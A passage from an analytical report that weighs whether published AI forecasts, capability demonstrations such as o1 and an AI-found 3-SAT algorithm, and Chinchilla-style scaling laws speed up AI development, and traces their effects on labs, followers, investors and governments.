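AI has a similar case, though the evidence is harder to interpret. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. On a difficult American school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, against 12% for OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-4o. Its score kept rising as OpenAI used more computing power to train it or let it work on each problem for longer. OpenAI didn't publish the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

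Ten weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model. Alibaba followed within days, and Google in December. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the finished model, R1, which roughly equalled o1 on the same exam. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and published a detailed account of how it trained the model.

Rivals had something comparable to o1 within months, but this isn't clear evidence of a demonstration effect, because they had more to go on than the knowledge that such a model was possible. OpenAI's announcement had disclosed part of the method, including the use of reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek was also already working on the problem, and in February 2024, seven months before o1, it had published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1. Mark Chen, a head of research at OpenAI, said that DeepSeek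 had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would be a way of copying know-how without reading a paper.

Ten weeks is also very little time to start a research programme from nothing. More plausibly, companies that already had promising experiments put more people and computing power into them because of o1. That would still have sped up their work, but probably by months rather than years.

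Within days of R1's release, a small team at Berkeley reproduced its central result on a simple number game for about $30. DeepSeek's paper also described two approaches that had failed, so readers could avoid them. Large companies with their own researchers could do a lot with the news that o1 existed, but people with hardly any money needed a published method and a model that anyone could download before they could take part.

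### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A mathematical case from October 2026 has a clearer record of who knew what and when. It concerns 3-SAT, a famous problem in computer science. The task is to decide whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition specifies a value for each of three variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. Trying every combination takes about 2^*n* steps.

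The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that no algorithm could do fundamentally better. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it states that there is some fixed number *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(*cn*) steps. OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent that grows like

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*).

The fraction multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c* and the hypothesis is false.

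OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations of the exponential time hypothesis on Monday 26 October, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, producing 14 million tokens (fragments of text) in the process. Anthropic describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent, and Самойлова's *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (2026) also reports that the companies reached the result separately.

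If so, Anthropic can't have learned from OpenAI's announcement that the hypothesis was false, because it had already known for ten days. But OpenAI had made a more general demonstration on 6 October, when it released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems, several of them in theoretical computer science (Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026)). Anthropic's model found its algorithm ten days later. The release may have encouraged Anthropic to try its models on other famous problems, but the dates also fit Anthropic having done that all along.

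Two companies that use similar tools are also more likely to make the same discovery at the same time. In July, Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* described how an MIT student and a pair of cryptographers in California had separately used the same OpenAI model to prove the same result. If frontier models keep producing the same results within weeks of each other, one lab's secrecy will do little to delay the others.

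Outsiders learned from the announcements that the hypothesis was false, and they responded quickly. By Wednesday, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own but that ChatGPT had been "invaluable in exploring definitions and proof approaches".

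Both companies had published complete proofs, so the outsiders who soon found simpler ones had the know-how as well as the knowledge that a proof was possible. Their success therefore isn't clear evidence of a demonstration effect. Mathematicians working on other AI proofs from October clearly relied on the details. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that they were posting shorter and shorter versions of OpenAI's proof about Landau–Siegel zeros, a problem in number theory. One of them, Bryce Kerr, begins by asking an AI to explain the new ideas and then tries to fill in the details himself. To isolate the effect of knowing that a proof exists, a lab would have to announce that a hypothesis was false, withhold the proof for a few months, and see whether anyone else found one.

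The case also shows that proving something possible doesn't always make it practical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. Someone who read only the headline might wrongly conclude that 3-SAT had become easy to solve.

### How close a forecast comes to a demonstration

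In the invented example, the forecast doubled the company's estimate from 20% to 40%. Odds are a better measure of the strength of evidence, and the forecast multiplied the company's odds by about 2.7, while the demonstration multiplied them by 36. Few AI forecasts deserve nearly that much weight, given how far the AI Futures Project's estimates moved in the three months before November. An investor who read both of the group's updates would have good reason to treat the second as a well-informed opinion rather than proof.

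A forecast also usually gives less information about method than a working system does. Seeing o1 was enough to know roughly what kind of system to build. People who read that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 learn that an expert group expects some company to succeed, but not how, or whether their own company could. The forecast might even discourage a company that is behind, if it leads the company to expect a richer rival to get there first.

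Publications about AI progress often contain measurements as well as predictions, and a measurement can show that a capability is achievable. AISI's report that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network shows that current AI can do this. The report reveals less if the public can already use the models, because customers and competitors can test released models themselves. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered work inside the company that outsiders could not observe. Of the publications discussed so far, it comes closest to revealing that something works before rivals could have found out on their own, although Anthropic's redactions removed much of the detail.

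A company also has less need of a forecast when each attempt is cheap. OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, according to Computational Complexity. That success rate would ruin the company in the invented example, but it is acceptable when attempts are cheap. If the project cost 1 instead of 30, it would be worth trying at any chance of success above 1%, and the company would hardly need a forecast to decide. Forecasts are more likely to matter for data centres and large training runs, which companies have to pay for long before they know what they will get.

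## Scaling laws and compute trends as a guide to spending

A scaling law reduces the financial risk of a large training run. It forecasts how much a model will improve with more computing power and shows how best to divide that power between a larger model and more training data. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* that such predictions guide decisions costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

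### The formula

The best-known scaling law comes from researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the form

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

*L* is the pretraining loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since text is never entirely predictable. *A*/*N*^*α* is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*^*β* is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers estimate the constants *E*, *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* by training many smaller models and fitting the formula to the results.

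Training takes about *C* = 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. Compute-optimal training means choosing the *N* and *D* that give the lowest loss for a given *C*. At that point, a 1% larger model would reduce the loss by as much as 1% more data would, and the best size is

*N* = *G* × (*C*/6)^(*β*/(*α* + *β*)), where *G* = (*αA*/*βB*)^(1/(*α* + *β*)).

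DeepMind's model Gopher, for example, took 5.76 × 10^23 operations to train. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *α* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *β* = 0.3658. With those constants, *G* is about 0.12 and the exponent is about 0.51, so the best model for Gopher's budget has about 72 billion parameters.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total predicted loss |
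|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Best division | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.081 | 0.077 | 1.97 |

This small difference in loss is worth a lot of money because, according to the formula, DeepMind could have matched Gopher with about half the computing power by training a smaller model on more data. The formula also predicts that ten times the computing power, divided optimally between model size and training data, would cut the loss above *E* by about a third.

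### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

An earlier OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), found that loss falls smoothly as model size, data and computing power increase, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Ten times the computing power would reduce loss by about 11%. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra computing power on larger models. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this meant that a developer with ten times the computing budget should make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data.

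Developers mostly increased model size rather than training data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Over the next two years, the largest models grew to 530 billion parameters, while most were still trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) reports that Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei have credited the discovery of scaling laws with leading them to build ever larger systems. This is good evidence that the discovery mattered but weaker evidence that publishing it did, because Amodei co-wrote the scaling laws paper and Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, so both would have known the results anyway. The behaviour of other companies is more informative about the effect of publication, and several adopted OpenAI's approach to training.

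They also adopted its mistake, which arose because Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule, which controls how much a model adjusts at each step, for runs of every length. The loss they measured partway through a long run was higher than it would have been in a run designed to stop there. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run, trained over 400 models, and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. By that rule, a developer with ten times the compute budget should make both about 3.2 times larger.

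To test this, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same computing power as Gopher. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Competitive forecasters had predicted on average that the best model would score 63.4% in June 2023, and Chinchilla beat that 15 months early. It was also much cheaper to run, since it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

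Chinchilla is one of the better candidates for a publication that sped up AI. Anyone who read the paper could train a better model with the chips they already had. Developers had been using too little data for about two years, so they might not have corrected the mistake quickly on their own. The corrected formula implies that Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model, took about three times as much computing power as it needed. So the 2020 paper had mixed effects, because it encouraged companies to spend more on training but also led them to waste much of what they spent.

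Developers soon went well past Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives ratios of about 143 for Meta's first seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 286 for its successor and 1,875 for the eight-billion-parameter LLaMA 3. Chinchilla's ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users can save money by training a small model at a higher ratio.

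### Epoch AI's correction

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best ratio of training tokens to parameters in three ways. Two gave about 20 tokens per parameter, but the published constants for the third, which used a formula, implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI investigated the discrepancy.

They didn't have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart in the paper, converting the position and colour of each dot into the size, training compute and loss of 240 models. Refitting the formula to this data gave a ratio of about 20. They also noticed that the original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. The team had also rounded *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the text, which made the published formula fit even worse.

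The work of Besiroglu and colleagues is hard to classify as either monitoring AI or advancing it. They were checking a claim, but their corrected constants could also help developers train models more efficiently. For Gopher's compute budget, a developer relying on the original constants would have chosen a model with 40 billion parameters, which by the corrected formula would have wasted about 12% of the compute. At 10^26 operations, the waste would have been about 23%. Besiroglu and colleagues pointed out that better estimates before runs of that size would save "a meaningful fraction" of the compute.

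Epoch AI's correction to the Chinchilla paper's constants probably gave frontier labs very little. DeepMind had already trained Chinchilla at 20 tokens per parameter, and two of its three methods supported that choice. A company planning a training run of 10^26 operations would also run its own tests. The correction most helped theorists, forecasters and developers with small budgets, who had to take the constants from the paper. Epoch AI could have announced the error without publishing the new constants, but anyone could have repeated the work from the same public chart.

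Other researchers have continued to check the recipe. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that its main advice holds up well. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identified systematic biases in one of the two methods that had seemed reliable, and proposed a replacement. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed over 50 papers on scaling laws and found that they often left out details needed to replicate them.

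### Compute data without a recipe

Compute trend data are purely descriptive. In November, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped had doubled in a single quarter, and that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a tool, introduced in September, for exploring the compute usage of five leading labs. Some of these figures are rough, and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that its estimates for individual developers are more tentative than Epoch AI's usual work.

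A developer can use data on compute trends to see whether it is falling behind or to argue for a larger budget, but not to get a better model out of the chips it already has. A scaling law can help it do that immediately, without more funding.

The two kinds of information are more useful together. If a developer knows how much computing power a rival is using, it can use a public scaling law to estimate how good the rival's next model will be. The estimate will be poor if the rival's methods are much better than the law assumes. In September, the small AI company Magic announced in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the computing power, for around $500,000. Someone who knew only how many chips Magic had would have badly underestimated its model.

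A description of a past training run can also serve as instructions if it is detailed enough. For example, other developers can copy LLaMA 3's ratio of tokens to parameters. Parameter and token counts show exactly how a company divided its training compute between model size and data, which the total alone doesn't reveal. Forecasters who worry about helping developers therefore have more reason to be careful with these counts than with total compute.

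### What labs withhold and what followers can work out

OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 published the formulas and constants for their scaling laws, along with much of their method. Frontier labs now reveal much less. For example, OpenAI's November loss record leaves out training compute, which Raschka would have liked to see on the chart's horizontal axis. Without the compute figures, outsiders can't fit a scaling law to the record or tell how much of the improvement came from using more compute.

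Competitors can still learn something about a lab's strategy from its published loss figures. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. A competitor could have used that information in 2024 to decide where to put its researchers, but it was mostly out of date by the time OpenAI published it.

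Magic was similarly selective about what it published. It released its scaling curves and the total compute of each run, but its table gives parameter and token counts only for four rival models, with dashes for Magic's own. The rivals' models are open-weight, and their developers had already published the token counts in technical reports. Magic attributes its gains to tens of changes in the model's design, training method and data, but doesn't identify them. Readers learn that a large improvement is possible but would have to work out most of it themselves.

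Magic explained how it looks for improvements, and a follower could use the same method. For each proposed change, it trains three models across a hundredfold range of computing power, fits a curve, and keeps the change if the curve suggests it will help at a larger scale. Followers have been deriving their own scaling laws for years. Besiroglu and colleagues note that DeepSeek reported one in early 2024. DeepSeek recommended increasing model size and data roughly in proportion, but with fewer tokens per parameter for higher-quality data.

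Public research now covers many cases that the Chinchilla paper didn't. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the formula to 117 training runs on computer code and published all the constants. The constants imply that a developer with ten times the budget should make its model about 2.4 times as large and train it on about 4.2 times as much data. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) extends the formula to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

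Small training runs can predict the results of much larger ones well. For the Delphi project, Held and the Marin Community trained 81 models with at most 3 × 10^20 operations each, and then seven larger ones, the largest with 333 times that much. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that the Delphi team's forecasts of the larger models' loss were off by an average of 0.018, and that a newer method halved the error. A standard Chinchilla fit was off by 0.149, about six times the predicted difference between Gopher and the best model for its budget. A follower therefore needs forecasting skill as well as data, though the data are cheap. At the price Magic gives for its own training, each of the 81 small runs would cost about $1,000 or less, and the largest test about $300,000.

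*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found usable scaling laws even in models with a few million parameters, provided that researchers tune the models rigorously and extrapolate carefully. Tuning is a skill in itself, and *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) notes that the Chinchilla law gives no guidance on hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training.

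Followers can't cheaply confirm results at the largest scales. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tested a way of enlarging a model during training and projected that it would be worth 2.7 times as much computing power in a run of 10^25 operations, which is about 8,000 times the size of the run used to check its scaling law. The projection could easily fail, since Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. If a frontier lab published a result from a run of that size, a follower would learn something it could otherwise find out only by paying for a similar run.

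## Who learns something new from public forecasts

Four kinds of reader have enough money or power to change how fast AI develops. They start with very different knowledge, so the same publication can surprise some of them and contain nothing new for others.

| Readers | What they know privately | What a public forecast can add | Decisions it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Their own unreleased models, costs and experiments | An outside estimate of how rivals are doing | How much to spend and how soon to release |
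| Followers | Their own results, and what they learn by using rivals' products | The pace they must match and what it costs | Whether to carry on, and which methods to copy |
| Investors | Company accounts, and what companies tell them when raising money | A technical opinion they couldn't form themselves | Which companies to back, and at what price |
| Governments | Intelligence, private briefings and some safety tests | A reason to treat AI as urgent | Funding, export controls, regulation and treaties |

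Evidence that a forecast influenced any of these readers varies widely in quality. The strongest evidence is a reader's own statement that the forecast changed a decision. More often, people say only that they read it, which is much weaker evidence. A citation is weaker still, because people tend to cite work that supports what they already think. A decision that follows a forecast may have had another cause, and claims of influence without any of this evidence are speculation.

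### Frontier labs

A common defence of publishing forecasts is that the people best placed to speed up AI learn the least from them. A lab sees its own models months before anyone else and has unpublished experimental results. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, observe that labs hold the most informative data on how far AI is automating AI research. Better information would also explain why company leaders were more accurate than most other forecasters in Todd's comparison of past predictions.

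In June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a well-known 165-page essay. He extrapolated scaling trends to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, could arrive by about 2027. He thought that only a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and the AI labs, could see this coming. An AI governance expert told Fortune (2025) that Aschenbrenner had written up "what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and friend of Aschenbrenner's, said the essay put into words what many AI researchers had felt. A former OpenAI employee remembered Aschenbrenner previewing its themes in a talk to the whole company, so some of OpenAI's staff had heard the argument before the public did.

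These statements come from insiders, although two of the three are anonymous and the third is from a friend. They are good evidence that the essay's central forecast was already familiar at the labs, but not that labs learn nothing from any public forecast, because a lab's private knowledge is mostly about itself. Anthropic didn't need METR's assessment to know how fast its own research was going, but OpenAI and Google may have learned something from it.

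The history of computer chips suggests that public forecasts can inform even the companies that make the technology. Moore's law began in 1965 as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Chipmakers knew more about their own products than any chart could show, but they learned from the curve how fast everyone else expected to move, and planned accordingly. Moore, who went on to co-found Intel, later called the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry recognised that a company that strayed from the curve would fall behind. Sarma and colleagues add that the American chip industry's association used the law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps.

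Moore was in a position to know, and his remark is some of the best evidence that a published trend can change what experts do. It is speculation to say that charts of time horizons or training compute affect AI labs in the same way. Chipmakers depended on the roadmaps partly because hundreds of suppliers had to have compatible equipment ready in the same year. An AI lab can change its training methods without consulting anyone, though it has to plan years ahead for data centres and electricity.

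One critic accused Epoch AI of speeding up AI by telling investors and policymakers that AI is a huge economic opportunity, by identifying the bottlenecks they should work around, and by building capability tests for developers to aim at. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, had already answered part of this charge soon after the group was founded in 2022. He thought talking about scaling was unlikely to push major companies to invest much more, because they already had huge incentives to do so.

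Sevilla's argument is stronger now than when he made it. A company can have a huge incentive without noticing it, and in 2022 the big companies were spending very little on AI by today's standards. Spending has since grown enormously, so expectations evidently changed. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a much more likely cause than any chart, because it showed investors and executives a product that millions of people wanted. Epoch AI's charts probably did have little effect, as Sevilla said, but because ChatGPT was much more persuasive rather than for the reason he gave.

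Sevilla's reply also leaves out tests such as FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI assembled to measure AI's ability. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. OpenAI presumably expected some benefit in return, perhaps guidance for its research or a respected test on which to advertise its progress. Sevilla has since conceded that FrontierMath plausibly speeds up AI development, but thinks the reliable evidence it provides about AI justifies this. A test like FrontierMath is therefore an exception to the rule that insiders learn least, because labs can run it repeatedly on models that nobody else has seen, whereas they learn little more from a forecast once they have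 read it.

Publishing forecasts could speed up frontier labs even if the labs learned nothing from them. Labs depend on outside money, chips and electricity, and on government permission to build. If a forecast persuades the people who control those things, a lab can grow faster.

### Followers

A developer behind the frontier can buy access to its rivals' products and hire their former staff, but it can't inspect their unreleased models or budgets. It can therefore learn more than a frontier lab from almost any publication. What it can do with the information depends on what limits its progress.

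The best-documented uses concern methods. In the paper reporting its own scaling law, DeepSeek discussed OpenAI's and DeepMind's scaling laws, noted that they disagreed, and ran experiments to resolve the difference. This citation is unusually informative because the paper describes how the earlier work led to a decision about training. However, we can't tell from it how much worse DeepSeek's models would have been without that work.

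The evidence for timelines is much weaker. A forecast that AGI is near could help a follower's managers win a bigger budget, but a follower that is short of chips can't do much with more urgency. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem and that the embargo on advanced chips was. If so, a forecast that made investors keener to fund DeepSeek would have had little effect on its progress, while a more efficient training method would have been very valuable.

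The sequence of events at Meta supports only speculation that the essay influenced the company's AI budget through Nat Friedman. Friedman was an early backer of Aschenbrenner's fund, and by the autumn of 2025 he was leading AI products at Meta, which was spending heavily to catch up. But Meta's interest in AI was much older than the essay, and Friedman had reportedly got to know Aschenbrenner after reading one of his blog posts in 2023.

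### Investors and the Situational Awareness fund

Investors probably have the most to learn. They can see a company's accounts and hear its sales pitch, but few can judge whether its technical claims are plausible. According to Fortune, Aschenbrenner turned ideas circulating in the labs into a story that appealed to investors willing to take risks. He said on a podcast that an investor could perhaps make 100 times their money if AGI "were priced in tomorrow".

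Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, when he published the essay. It bought shares in companies that would benefit from AI, such as chipmakers and power suppliers, and bet against industries that might lose out. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the fund started with roughly $225 million from backers including Friedman, Daniel Gross and Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison.

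The dates make it doubtful that this money was a direct result of publishing the forecast. Patrick Collison had reportedly met Aschenbrenner at a dinner in 2021, and Friedman had known of him since 2023. The fund and the essay appeared together, so these backers may have decided to invest before the essay was public. They may have seen drafts or heard the argument in conversation, in which case the forecast would have influenced them before it was published.

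Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor, is a better witness because he both read the essay and invested in the fund. Duncan, who invested personally and later became an adviser to the fund, told Fortune that the essay was "provocative". He also gave other reasons, including that Aschenbrenner and his research director, the AI forecaster Carl Shulman, were insiders building an investment vehicle around their own view. Duncan said that when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and many investors sold their AI shares in a panic, the fund bought. A major technology fund reportedly decided not to sell after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine."

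The anecdote is second-hand, but it describes a specific decision by a specific kind of investor, which is rare in this debate. The technology fund was relying on Aschenbrenner's judgement about a news event seven months after his essay came out. This suggests that the essay's most important effect on investors may have been to establish him as somebody worth listening to, and that readers may remember who made a forecast even after they forget its details.

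The fund's assets eventually passed $20 billion. According to Stanciuc, it had returned 439% by one measure. If that figure covers the fund's whole life, the original $225 million would have grown to only about $1.2 billion, so most of the rest must have come from later investors or borrowing. Those investors could see the fund's returns as well as an essay. It had already gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, and a return like that attracts money to almost any strategy.

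Then AI infrastructure shares fell sharply in July 2026. The fund had reportedly borrowed enough to hold positions worth four times its own capital, and it lost about two-thirds of its value within the month. Its lenders demanded more collateral, which forced it to sell nearly all its publicly traded shares, reportedly to the investment firm Citadel. Within about a week, it had made a new $400 million investment.

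It is unclear how much any of this accelerated AI. An investor who buys a company's existing shares pays the previous owner, not the company. Heavy buying can push up the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money by issuing new shares, but a forced sale has the opposite effect. In 2025, a former strategist in the effective altruism movement, which has done much to promote concern about AI risk, argued to Fortune that at the scale of Aschenbrenner's fund "you're meaningfully providing capital". The fund then had about $1.5 billion and mostly bought listed shares, so the claim somewhat overstated its importance.

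The case is stronger today. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported in November 2026 that the fund now has more than $10 billion, mostly in private companies, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic. If the fund bought the stake from Anthropic, its money went to a frontier lab. But it may have paid far less than $5 billion, and Anthropic had plenty of other willing investors. At the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic is reportedly seeking for its stock market listing, $5 billion would buy less than half a percent of the company. The purchase is a documented link between a forecaster and a frontier lab's finances, but it probably made little difference to how much Anthropic could spend.

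### The call for a national project

When Aschenbrenner announced the fund, *ChanaMessinger's Shortform* guessed that the essay's influence on policymakers would matter more. According to Fortune, Aschenbrenner wanted the essay to alert American leaders to AI as George Kennan's "Long Telegram" had alerted them in 1946 to the Soviet threat, which they had underestimated. He argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China and that the government would have to take charge of the leading labs.

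The essay seems to have reached Washington. Fortune reports that policymakers and national security officials passed it around, but names none of them. Ivanka Trump, who held no office, praised it herself on social media. Within two months, the national security publication Lawfare ran a critique, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), which argued that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed further scrutiny. The critique shows that people concerned with national security took the essay seriously enough to dispute it.

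In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The proposal is similar enough to Aschenbrenner's that influence is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it. Americans who want the government to build something quickly often invoke the Manhattan Project, and AI companies had been telling Washington for some time that they were competing with China.

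The government didn't do what the essay recommended. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay's predictions in 2026 and found that those about politics had mostly failed or gone into reverse. Commercial deals and looser export controls contradicted the tight security that Aschenbrenner had expected. Dubach found his forecasts of computing and energy trends more convincing. If the essay influenced the government at all, it may have strengthened belief in a race with China without winning support for the measures meant to make that race safer. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI when Aschenbrenner did, had a similar fear. He told Fortune that people who wanted to speed up AI at all costs would use the essay even if its author disagreed with them. Aaronson's prediction is hard to test because such people already had other arguments.

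### Vance and AI 2027

The clearest case of a forecast reaching a senior official came a year later, with *AI 2027*. In it, Kokotajlo and four colleagues described month by month how AI might surpass humans and escape their control while an American company raced a Chinese one. They published it in April 2025, partly so that people could later check who had been right. In a footnote, they denied trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, writing "we emphatically are not doing this".

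The next month, Vice President JD Vance discussed AI with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*. Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". He didn't name the author or the title, but it's fairly clear that he meant the scenario, because Douthat had recently interviewed Kokotajlo about it on the podcast Interesting Times. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Vance "appeared to reference" the scenario, while Axios' *First look* (2026) stated as a fact that he had read it.

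Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from this answer. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* argues that if AI 2027 was meant to make officials take a pause seriously, it failed completely, because so much of its plot concerns the threat from China. A commenter objects that American officials had wanted to beat China in every emerging technology for more than a decade, and that getting a vice president to discuss a pause without dismissing it was an enormous success.

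The commenter's argument about the race is stronger. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that Vance told a summit in Paris that February, two months before *AI 2027* came out, that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. So the scenario can't have given him his basic attitude. The interview is weak evidence either way about whether it made him more open to a pause, since Douthat raised the subject and Vance committed himself to nothing. His statement is good evidence that he read the forecast, but it doesn't show that he changed a belief or a decision because of it.

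Other officials' actions over the following months suggest that Kokotajlo's story had little immediate effect on policy. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks publicly sided with those who think humans remain in control. In September, his colleague Sriram Krishnan defined the race with China as a contest to get most of the world using American chips, models and applications, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Winning that race for customers is quite different from being the first to build the superhuman AI in Kokotajlo's story.

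Krishnan had evidently heard of the scenario, though. After Kokotajlo moved his own forecast back to about 2030, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan was angry at having been misled. He had less reason to be than it might seem, because *Introducing AI 2027*, an announcement by one of the co-authors, had asked readers to treat the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the authors saw only about a one in five chance of events moving that quickly. Most of them expected things to take longer. But the title gave a date, and a title reaches far more people than a qualification does. A forecaster considering how officials will respond has to think about the version they are likely to remember.

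By July 2026, according to Axios, the administration had "just" come around to the idea of AI safety. This was 14 months after Vance's interview but only about a month after the Five Eyes warned about AI and cyberattacks. Much more capable models had also appeared by then. The warning and the new models are at least as likely to have changed officials' minds as a scenario they had known about for more than a year. The AI Futures Project itself doesn't seem to have counted on officials' attention. When it published a new plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 that summer, Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

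Sarma and colleagues suggest a reason for this kind of inaction. Officials have often made little use of forecasts, partly because they can't tell from a probability which decision would change it. Vance had the same problem. He could have accepted every date in *AI 2027* and still not have known whether China would stop if America did.

### Chinese officials and companies

There is no well-documented case of a Chinese official or company changing its plans because of a Western AI timeline. DeepSeek's use of scaling laws is good evidence that Chinese developers read Western technical work closely. Someone in Beijing has very likely read two of the most widely discussed American forecasts, but that doesn't mean anyone there acted on them.

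The Chinese government also committed itself to AI long before either forecast. In 2017, its State Council adopted a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* can't have caused that decision, but they might have affected how urgently officials pursued the plan or how much importance they gave to AGI in particular. Evidence of this would be a policy document that cites either forecast, or an official's account of why a budget changed.

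Chinese readers may have had more to learn from the American response to the forecasts than from the forecasts themselves. A scenario by a small non-profit reveals very little about what the US government will do. When the vice president says publicly that America might not pause for fear that China wouldn't, Chinese officials learn something about American intentions from someone who can influence them. Whether any of them drew that conclusion is speculation, but a forecast could affect a government in this way even if that government never took its dates seriously.

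## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

AI developers also read about each other. A lab that learns how close its rivals are might cut corners to stay ahead, or might find that it has time to be careful. There is little direct evidence about which response is more common, so researchers have mostly studied the question with mathematical models of races. Their results conflict, mainly because the models are based on different assumptions about luck and about what developers can do once they know how close their rivals are.

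### When the best performer always wins

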